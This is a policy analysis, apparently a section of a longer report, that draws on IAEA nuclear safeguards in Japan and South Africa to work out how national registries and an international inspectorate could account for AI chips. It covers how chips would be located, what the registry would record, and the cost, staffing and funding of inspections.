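Every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must run its own system to account for and control nuclear material. The IAEA verifies that system's findings, partly through its own measurements, but does not keep the primary accounts. An international inspectorate for AI chips would likewise need a registry in each country that keeps the national total for it to check.

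### From a Japanese plant to Vienna

Japan receives more IAEA inspection than any other country, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019). A 1957 law allows only licensed users to hold nuclear material. Each user must set up an accounting system, keep records, file reports and admit inspectors. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, created after the Fukushima accident, issues the licences and approves each user's accounting rules. It delegates most of the routine work to the Nuclear Material Control Center, a non-profit foundation funded mostly by the government.

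Operators file three main reports. An inventory change report lists receipts, shipments and other changes. A physical inventory listing lists everything found at the stocktaking. A material balance report compares the books with that stock and shows the material unaccounted for (MUF). The Center compares each report with the facility's earlier ones and with those of other facilities, to catch shipments that only one side recorded. It asks operators to correct mistakes and converts the data into the IAEA's format. The regulator then sends the reports to the IAEA through the foreign ministry.

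In 2025, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority received 4,958 reports from 2,177 facilities and other locations. About three-quarters came from 1,877 minor users, such as laboratories that stain microscope samples with a little uranium. These users report twice a year. The IAEA exempts their material from safeguards, but Japan voluntarily tells the agency the amounts. The other 1,208 reports were 571 inventory change reports, 318 material balance reports and 319 physical inventory listings.

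Japan also inspects its own nuclear plants, mostly alongside the IAEA. These inspections took 1,954 person-days in 2025. The three reprocessing facilities accounted for 717 of them, or about 239 each, even though Rokkasho has not opened and Tokai has closed permanently. The 58 power reactors accounted for 183, or about three each. The work of a chip registry would be closer to reactor inspection if it only listed chips, and closer to reprocessing inspection if it also had to account for chip-hours.

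Japan's accounts also record conditions set by foreign suppliers. Of the 213 tonnes of plutonium in Japan at the end of 2025, most of it still inside spent fuel, 150 tonnes fell under the cooperation agreement with the United States. The regulator counts material covered by several agreements under each one. A chip registry would need to mark chips exported under an American licence in a similar way.

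### How good books change inspections

The IAEA's work depends on how well these national systems function. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *国際原子力機関（IAEA）による「2020 年版保障措置声明」の公表について* (2023), a summary of the agency's safeguards statement for 2020, reports that some states still had no such system. Some national authorities lacked legal powers, money or technical skill, or were not independent of the plants they oversaw.

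The model agreement of 1972 allows the IAEA to consider these differences when it decides how much to inspect. The agency can consider whether a state's reports arrive promptly and match what inspectors find, and whether plant operators are independent of the people who run the national accounting system.

In 2004, the IAEA began to reduce its routine inspection effort in Japan, especially at light-water reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. It came to rely more on random inspections at short notice, for which operators must always be ready. Good bookkeeping was only part of the reason. Japan also had an additional protocol, and the IAEA had concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The Japanese case therefore doesn't show how much good accounts alone can reduce the need for inspections.

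Some countries share the work of accounting for nuclear material. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, collects accounts and sends its own inspectors to civil nuclear plants throughout the European Union. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA and seven Euratom members took effect in 1977. Argentina and Brazil have a joint accounting agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants.

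### South Africa's first report

When a state comes under safeguards, it sends the IAEA an initial report of all its existing nuclear material as the starting point for its accounts. Inspectors verify this report, and the state updates it in later reports.

South Africa's agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. The country had built six nuclear weapons and had finished removing and melting down their uranium ten days earlier. In an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, an IAEA veteran recalled that South Africa presented the ingots as part of its initial inventory. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that the report that reached Vienna in October did not mention the weapons program.

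Inspectors could measure the uranium they were shown. To judge whether there should have been more, they had to reconstruct what the country had produced since the 1970s. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so

uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the depleted uranium left over.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the attempt. The agreement required operators to keep records for only five years, but many older records had survived, including figures for electricity use since 1980. The uranium-235 accounts did not balance at either of the country's two enrichment plants. A likely reason was that the pilot plant, which had made the weapons uranium, had measured its depleted uranium poorly because managers thought the material had little value.

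Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, gives the numbers for the pilot plant. It had left 370,643 kg of depleted uranium in some 600 cylinders. The average uranium-235 content was 0.456 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. At two standard deviations, the uncertainty was

2 × 0.00071 × 370,643 kg ≈ 526 kg of uranium-235,

or 21 significant quantities. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, which ran the plant, said this was more than five times the actual discrepancy. The discrepancy was therefore less than about 105 kg, which could still have been four significant quantities.

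President de Klerk revealed the weapons program in March 1993. By then the inspectors were re-examining the plant's history, going through many thousands of operating records to estimate how much high-enriched uranium it could have made. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), this work greatly reduced the discrepancy, and the declared amount was consistent with the plant's capacity. The discrepancy at the second plant, which made only low-enriched uranium, was still unresolved. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went to the weapons program, because the staff regarded it as ordinary metal.

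The conclusion about the weapons uranium seems sound, but it depended on old records that South Africa had no duty to keep and on a government that wanted to cooperate. The IAEA did not conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its statement for 2010.

### Finding the chips already sold

A chip registry would start with millions of chips that nobody has tracked centrally. Their value helps here. At about $30,000 each, chips appear in company accounts and insurance papers, unlike South Africa's depleted uranium. Manufacturers also know how many they sold. For each country, an authority could calculate

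unlocated chips = chips supplied − chips re-exported or destroyed − chips registered.

Suppose sellers' records show that a country received 1 million H100s. Owners register 970,000 and can prove that another 20,000 were exported or destroyed. The remaining 10,000 are only 1 percent of the total, but they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Since 960 H100s could do the same in a month, the registry would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the chips to leave fewer than that unaccounted for. The sales records would have to be equally accurate, which is unlikely because smugglers use false papers.

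Scher and colleagues devote an appendix of their draft treaty to this search. They would begin with mandatory declarations and several years of sales records from chip and server makers. The table shows their deadlines and the methods they consider very useful for a government searching its own territory. It also shows how long a cluster of each size would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP under their assumptions, which imply faster computation than those used above.

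| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Deadline | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Very useful methods besides mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Inspections, interviews, buying or storing chips, sting operations, watching the black market |
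| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Buying or storing chips, sting operations, watching the black market |

Each deadline falls at about the time when the smallest clusters it covers could finish a forbidden run, but clusters just below the next size threshold could finish much sooner. A cluster of 9,000 chips, for example, could finish a run in 31 hours and complete seven before its Day 10 deadline. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking governments to start monitoring clusters above 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect.

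On the first day, inspectors would also go to the largest data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. Later they would visit other places with heavy power use, such as aluminium smelters, in case somebody had converted one into a secret data center. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to larger monitored sites. Governments could pay owners to hand over or store their chips, and buy broken ones so that nobody repaired them.

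Most chips should be quick to find through sales records because most are in a few large facilities. Sales records are less useful for finding chips that have changed hands informally. Scher and colleagues suggest adding location tracking through software updates, though owners could refuse to install them.

Owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to declare them if they expect to lose them. An amnesty would reward people who broke export rules, but without one the opening inventory would probably omit many of the chips with the poorest records. A government could limit the reward by letting owners keep using the chips only in a monitored data center.

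### Reporting duties that already exist

Governments already collect some of the information, though none of the duties described here produces a list of individual chips.

In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The reports under the November 2026 export rule cover only certain shipments abroad, so they can't serve as an inventory of chips in the country.

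A 2024 EU energy-efficiency regulation covers much smaller sites. It requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, about what 385 H100s would draw, to report their size, energy and water use, and server capacity once a year, but not chip serial numbers. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the notification does not identify who owns the chips.

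China licenses commercial data centers as telecommunications businesses, and companies that offer generative AI to the public have to file with the internet regulator. Through these procedures, the government has contacts at many of the relevant companies, but it would not learn which chips each company has.

The European reports are the most useful starting point because a regulator could add a chip list to a form operators already fill in. The American threshold was far too high for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since a cluster just below it could reach that limit in about seven hours.

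### What a chip registry would record

A national registry could combine the Japanese reports with rules that governments already apply to other valuable property. One possible division of work looks like this:

| Entry | Who files it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of the chip and its dies, and its performance | Manufacturer | Before the chip leaves the factory |
| Owner and ultimate parent company | Seller and buyer | Within seven days of a sale |
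| Building where the chip is | Data-center operator | Before a move and again on arrival |
| Condition: working, spare, under repair, destroyed or missing | Data-center operator | Monthly, or at once if missing |
| Large cloud customers and their parent companies | Cloud operator | Monthly |
| Conditions of an export licence | Exporter | At export |

For chips already in use, the current owner would file the first entry. The operator would keep rack positions in a log on site and give inspectors a full list at each stocktaking. Software could record the daily replacements.

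Both the buyer and the seller should confirm a sale, since otherwise a seller could explain a missing chip by naming an invented buyer. A government could give buyers a stronger incentive to report by making ownership of a chip pass only when the registry records the sale, as Germany does for land. It could also collect a deposit of, say, 5 percent of the price and return it over five years as long as the chip stays registered. That deposit, about $1,500 per H100, would be enough to remind a careless owner to keep the chip registered but probably too little to stop a smuggler.

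Rentals need a separate entry, with a threshold measured in chip-hours rather than chips. The draft treaty requires approval for training above 10²² FLOP, which an H100 reaches after about 7,000 hours at the working rate used above. A cloud operator could therefore report the name of every customer that uses more than 7,000 chip-hours in a month. The registry would have to add up smaller amounts over time and across providers, or customers could split their work to stay below the threshold.

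Japan accounts for all safeguarded nuclear material on its territory, whoever supplied it. Likewise, a chip in Malaysia would belong in Malaysia's registry even if a Chinese company owned it. The registry would also record the parent company, so international inspectors could add up one company's chips across several countries. They would need that total to notice a training run spread over many sites.

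Small holders could report as Japan's minor users do. A university department with fewer than 16 H100-equivalents might file two short reports a year, giving a total without serial numbers.

Some of this information would have to stay secret. A fully public registry would let journalists and researchers look for sites missing from it, but it would also show thieves where the chips are. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty permits military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, so a complete list of locations would also identify potential targets. A government could publish national totals, as Japan does for each type of nuclear facility, and show the details only to inspectors. The national authority could keep customers' names to itself unless inspectors had a specific question.

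### Can a state check its own companies?

A government may be a poor judge of companies that it owns or relies on. The United States wants its AI companies to stay ahead of China's, and state-owned telecommunications companies run many of China's data centers. National accounts may reveal little in such cases. In South Africa, for example, the Atomic Energy Corporation made the uranium for the country's nuclear bombs, kept the accounts and then explained them to the IAEA.

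Japan keeps its regulator separate from the companies that run its power reactors. This separation helps guard against a dishonest company, but it gives other countries little protection against a dishonest Japanese government, which also pays for most of the Center's work. That protection has to come from the IAEA's own inspectors. At Rokkasho, for example, the IAEA and the Center share a laboratory but evaluate the results separately.

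Scher and colleagues distinguish between a government that overlooks chips and one that hides them. A competent registry can correct oversights. To address concealment, they want the United States and China to check each other with their own intelligence services, and international inspectors to interview staff and examine samples of the sales records.

Records from another country are especially valuable because the receiving government cannot remove a mismatch by editing its own database. Chips that a country makes at home, such as those from SMIC in China, lack this protection. For these, the arrangement between Argentina and Brazil is a possible model, because each country has a reason to look closely at the other's nuclear plants.

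Even a registry kept by an untrustworthy government would have some use, because it would commit that government to a specific list. If a defector or a satellite image later led inspectors to an unlisted cluster, they would not have to argue whether the government should have declared those chips.

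## What the IAEA spends and what accounting for chips would cost

The IAEA's safeguards department is small for its task. In the late 2010s, it had 918 staff and contractors and spent €138.6 million a year from the agency's regular budget, plus €18.9 million from voluntary contributions. An agency for AI chips would have fewer sites to visit if it covered only the largest data centers, and far more if it covered every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

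### The workload and the budget

The table compares the IAEA's workload in the late 2010s with the latest available figures.

| Measure | Late 2010s | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| States with safeguards agreements | 183 | 191 (2025) |
| Facilities and other locations | 1,314 | over 1,380 (2024) |
| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | nearly 3,000 (2025) |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 (2023) |
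| Seals installed or verified | 24,800 | over 24,000 (2025) |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | nearly 1,400 (2025) |

Dividing the €157.5 million by the agency's workload at the time gives about €120,000 per facility, €52,000 per verification and €11,600 per day in the field. IAEA (2024) defines days in the field as calendar days spent on work such as inspections, design checks and visits under the additional protocol. The agency then had 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards, so it spent about €740 a year on each. These averages include laboratories, equipment and analysts in Vienna, which is why a day in the field costs much more than an inspector's salary for that day.

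According to an IAEA brochure, the agency has over 275 inspectors, who spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 50 days each. This tight schedule is easily disrupted. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels* reports that inspectors spent another 2,135 days in quarantine in 2021.

The amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities keep growing, according to the head of the safeguards department in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Funding has not kept pace. In the 1980s, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a group of major Western contributors began letting the budgets of UN organisations rise only with inflation. The group later stopped allowing even that increase, which amounts to a yearly cut in real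 terms. The IAEA has relied more on voluntary contributions and on work that needs no travel. It acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025.

### How the IAEA spreads its effort

The agency also saves effort by treating states differently. Its state-level approach sorts a state's possible paths to a weapon by how long they would take, from "near term" (two years or less) to "long term" (five years or more). Short paths and those that involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, get more inspections. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states by mid-2025. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. The method was meant to fit within existing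 resources, so this result doesn't show that those resources were sufficient.

Path length would be a poor way to rank countries by their chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 80 chip-years, so any country with 40 H100s could finish one within two years. Nearly every country with a university computing center would be in the top category. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a country would need 4,000 H100s to finish in the same time, so the ranking would separate countries better.

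The IAEA's treatment of small holders is more useful. Ninety-nine of the 191 states have a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual duties for countries with little or no nuclear material. Thirteen of them still use the original version, which does not require even an initial inventory. The agency says it can no longer draw a conclusion about those 13. A chip agency could likewise spare small countries most inspections, but it should still ask them for a list of their chips.

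### How many chips there are, and who owns them

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. These chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total grew at the same rate, it would reach about 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Newer chips often count as two or more H100s, so the number of physical chips might be around 19 million.

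If one significant quantity is the number of chips that can reach the limit in a month, the 38 million H100-equivalents amount to about 40,000 significant quantities at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 400 at 10²⁶. Both are well below the IAEA's 212,814.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so an agency that directed its inspections to where the chips are would spend much of its time with American companies. The United States offers nuclear facilities for IAEA inspection only voluntarily.

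Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion. One company often owns a site that another uses, so inspectors might need both to cooperate. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center, and Anthropic uses it.

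### An estimate for two scopes

The cost of counting chips depends on how many sites there are, how often inspectors visit and how long they stay. The table below divides the 38 million H100-equivalents among three groups of sites. The division is a guess, though it is consistent with how concentrated chip ownership is.

| Group | Sites | H100-equivalents per site | Visits a year | Inspector-days per visit | Inspector-days a year |
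|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 100 | 200,000 | 12 | 10 | 12,000 |
| Medium | 1,400 | 10,000 | 4 | 5 | 28,000 |
| Small | 20,000 | 200 | 1 | 2 | 40,000 |

At two H100-equivalents per chip, each of the largest sites has 100,000 chips. Inspectors spend three of the ten days there checking a random sample of 300 chips, which gives a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss if 1,000 are missing. They spend the other seven on deliveries, repairs, retired chips and changes to the building.

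The narrow scope covers only the 100 largest sites, and the broad scope covers all three groups. If chip inspectors also spend 50 days a year in the field at €11,600 a day, the narrow scope needs 240 inspectors and about €140 million a year, a little less than the IAEA spent on safeguards in the late 2010s. The broad scope needs 1,600 inspectors and €930 million. Half of that would go to the small sites, which have only about a tenth of the computing power.

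The next table changes one assumption at a time. For example, to detect the loss of only 100 chips, inspectors have to check about 2,950 chips. This takes 31 inspector-days instead of three and raises the total for each visit from ten inspector-days to 38.

| Assumption | Inspectors | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow scope** | 240 | €140 million |
| Detect the loss of 100 chips instead of 1,000 (38 inspector-days per visit) | 910 | €530 million |
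| Visit every week instead of every month | 1,040 | €600 million |
| **Broad scope** | 1,600 | €930 million |
| Visit only 5 percent of small sites each year | 840 | €490 million |
| Small sites average 50 H100-equivalents instead of 200 | 4,000 | €2.3 billion |

For the narrow scope, the cost depends mostly on how small a loss inspectors have to notice and how quickly. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP permits the cheaper version, while a limit of 10²⁴ would require inspectors to notice smaller losses sooner, which would cost more. For the broad scope, the cost depends mostly on the number of small sites, which is the figure governments know least about. Inspectors could avoid most of that cost by visiting a few small sites at random and collecting short written reports from the rest.

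The cost per day is also uncertain. Chip inspectors would not need plutonium laboratories, but they might need specialists who can open a chip and examine its circuits. Prices have risen since the late 2010s, so all the amounts should probably be about 30 percent higher.

These costs would still be small compared with what companies pay for the chips. Buyers added 23 million H100-equivalents in a year, as the total grew from 15 to 38 million. At $15,000 each, those would cost $345 billion. The assumed price is half that of an H100 because newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar. With the 30 percent added and a euro at $1.15, the narrow scope would cost about 0.06 percent of this sum and the broad scope 0.4 percent.

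### Growth under a flat budget

The number of facilities and other locations under IAEA safeguards rose by about 5 percent between the late 2010s and 2024. If the number of large data centers grew 2.5-fold a year, as new capacity does, an agency with a fixed budget could visit each one 12 times in the first year, about five times in the second and twice in the third.

The real decline would be slower, because much of the growth comes from larger sites, which take longer to check. But the time needed grows more slowly than the number of chips. If a site grew from 100,000 to 250,000 chips, checking a sample large enough to detect the same loss of 1,000 chips would take about 7½ inspector-days instead of three, and the whole visit would take 14½ instead of ten. The inspectors' work would therefore cost less per chip if chips were concentrated in a few giant sites.

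### What automation could replace

Cameras and radiation sensors at some plants already send their data to IAEA offices, which saves many trips. Software that recognises objects in surveillance images has also cut the time inspectors spend reviewing footage, and by mid-2025 the agency had authorised it at seven facilities in Canada. Yet the number of field days has not fallen since the late 2010s, which suggests that automation has helped the same staff handle more work.

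Accounting for chips should be easier to automate than accounting for fuel assemblies, because a working chip can respond to a message. The IAEA similarly uses remote connections to confirm that some of its own instruments are still in place, although its registry holds about 55,600 items and it lists "reducing unverified assets" among its tasks. If location checks let inspectors visit the 100 largest sites every three months instead of every month, the narrow scope would need only 80 inspectors and €46 million a year. CSET's cost simulations also suggest that automation would lower costs.

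Accounting for chip-hours would shift spending from people to equipment. The IAEA's 55,600 items of equipment cost over €259 million, or about €4,700 each. At eight chips per server, the 100 largest sites would have 1.25 million servers. A protected meter for each server at the IAEA's average price would bring the total to about €5.8 billion. Spread over five years, that is roughly eight times the yearly cost of the inspectors. Mass-produced meters would be much cheaper than the IAEA's equipment, which manufacturers build in small numbers, but even at €500 each they would add about €125 million a year.

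The IAEA also has to replace equipment as it wears out. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacing its current equipment will cost more than the funding it has historically received for this purpose. A chip agency that bought all its meters in one year would later have to pay to replace them all at about the same time.

### Finding and training inspectors

New IAEA inspectors take a six-month course. Eleven people completed it in the year to June 2025, and another 11 had started in March. At 22 graduates a year, a chip agency would need 11 years to train 240 inspectors and more than 70 to train 1,600. It could run larger courses, but inspectors have to practise in real facilities, which the IAEA depends heavily on member states to provide. Operators of AI data centers might be reluctant to host trainees from rival countries.

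People who understand AI hardware can also earn more at the companies they would inspect. An inspector who hopes to work for one of those companies has a reason to be lenient, and one who leaves for a competitor brings knowledge of how the inspected company builds its data centers. The agency could reduce both risks with good pay, mixed teams and a waiting period before inspectors join the industry, though these measures would make recruitment harder or more expensive. Technicians could do much of the routine counting, leaving scarce specialists to examine disputed chips and suspicious workloads.

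Stationing inspectors permanently at a site would use their time better but require more of them. To keep two on duty around the clock, a site would need about ten inspectors, each working 220 shifts a year. The 100 largest sites would therefore need about 1,000 inspectors, who would cost €172 million at the IAEA's average spending of about €172,000 per member of staff. If each needed as much support from laboratories and headquarters as an IAEA inspector does, the total would be about €570 million.

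### Who would pay

The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the IAEA's annual budget, or roughly $250 million, and both increasingly pay late, according to nuclear-news. In June 2026, the agency's director general warned that it would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments. A member can delay payment without penalty until it falls more than two years behind, when it loses its vote. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, describes reported US limits on funding for two nonproliferation agencies, even though the State Department credits them with directly advancing US security.

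The same arrangement would be more dangerous for chips, because the two largest contributors would also have the most to inspect. Either could weaken the inspections of its own companies by paying late. Voluntary contributions would not solve this, since donors can choose what their money pays for and might prefer to fund inspections in other countries.

A levy on new chips would be harder to withhold. At the prices assumed above, 0.4 percent of the sale price would pay for the broad scope, and a few manufacturers could collect it. Unlike the IAEA's budget, this income would also grow with the number of chips. But it would depend on sales. If the treaty restricted chip production, the agency's income would fall, but it would still have to count the chips already in use, so members would have to build up a reserve or guarantee a minimum income.

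### What operators would pay

Operators would need staff to keep records and accompany inspectors, but interruptions could cost them much more. Suppose inspectors test 300 chips a month at a site where all 100,000 chips are training one model. If every test stopped the whole run for ten minutes, the site would lose 600 hours a year, or 7 percent of its working time. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the lost time would cost $180 million a year, more than inspecting all 100 sites would cost under the narrow scope.

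Almost all of this loss is avoidable. If the operator can swap in a spare server for the tested one without stopping the run, the site loses the use of only eight chips for perhaps an hour per test. That is about 29,000 chip-hours a year, worth less than $90,000. Operators have their own reasons to develop software that can do this, since ordinary faults interrupt large runs too. Until it works reliably, inspectors could test chips during planned maintenance, as long as the operator does not learn in advance which chips they will test.

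The cost of disclosure is harder to estimate. A list of chips by rack, with floor plans and network diagrams, would show a competitor how a company builds its clusters and how fast it is expanding. If the list leaked, the company would bear the loss, while the agency would suffer mainly damage to its reputation. Keeping the detailed records on site, as the IAEA does with some design information, reduces this risk but makes comparing sites slower.

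Delay could be the largest cost. If a $35 billion campus loses its value evenly over five years, each week it sits finished but unused costs about $135 million. That somewhat overstates the loss, because the buildings last longer than the chips. But owners have little spare cash to absorb delays. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the five largest owners was on course to exceed their operating cash flow that summer. An agency that saved money by employing too few inspectors could therefore impose far larger costs on the companies waiting for them. A treaty could limit the wait to, say, five days, after which the operator could switch on the new hall while the inspectors finished their checks.
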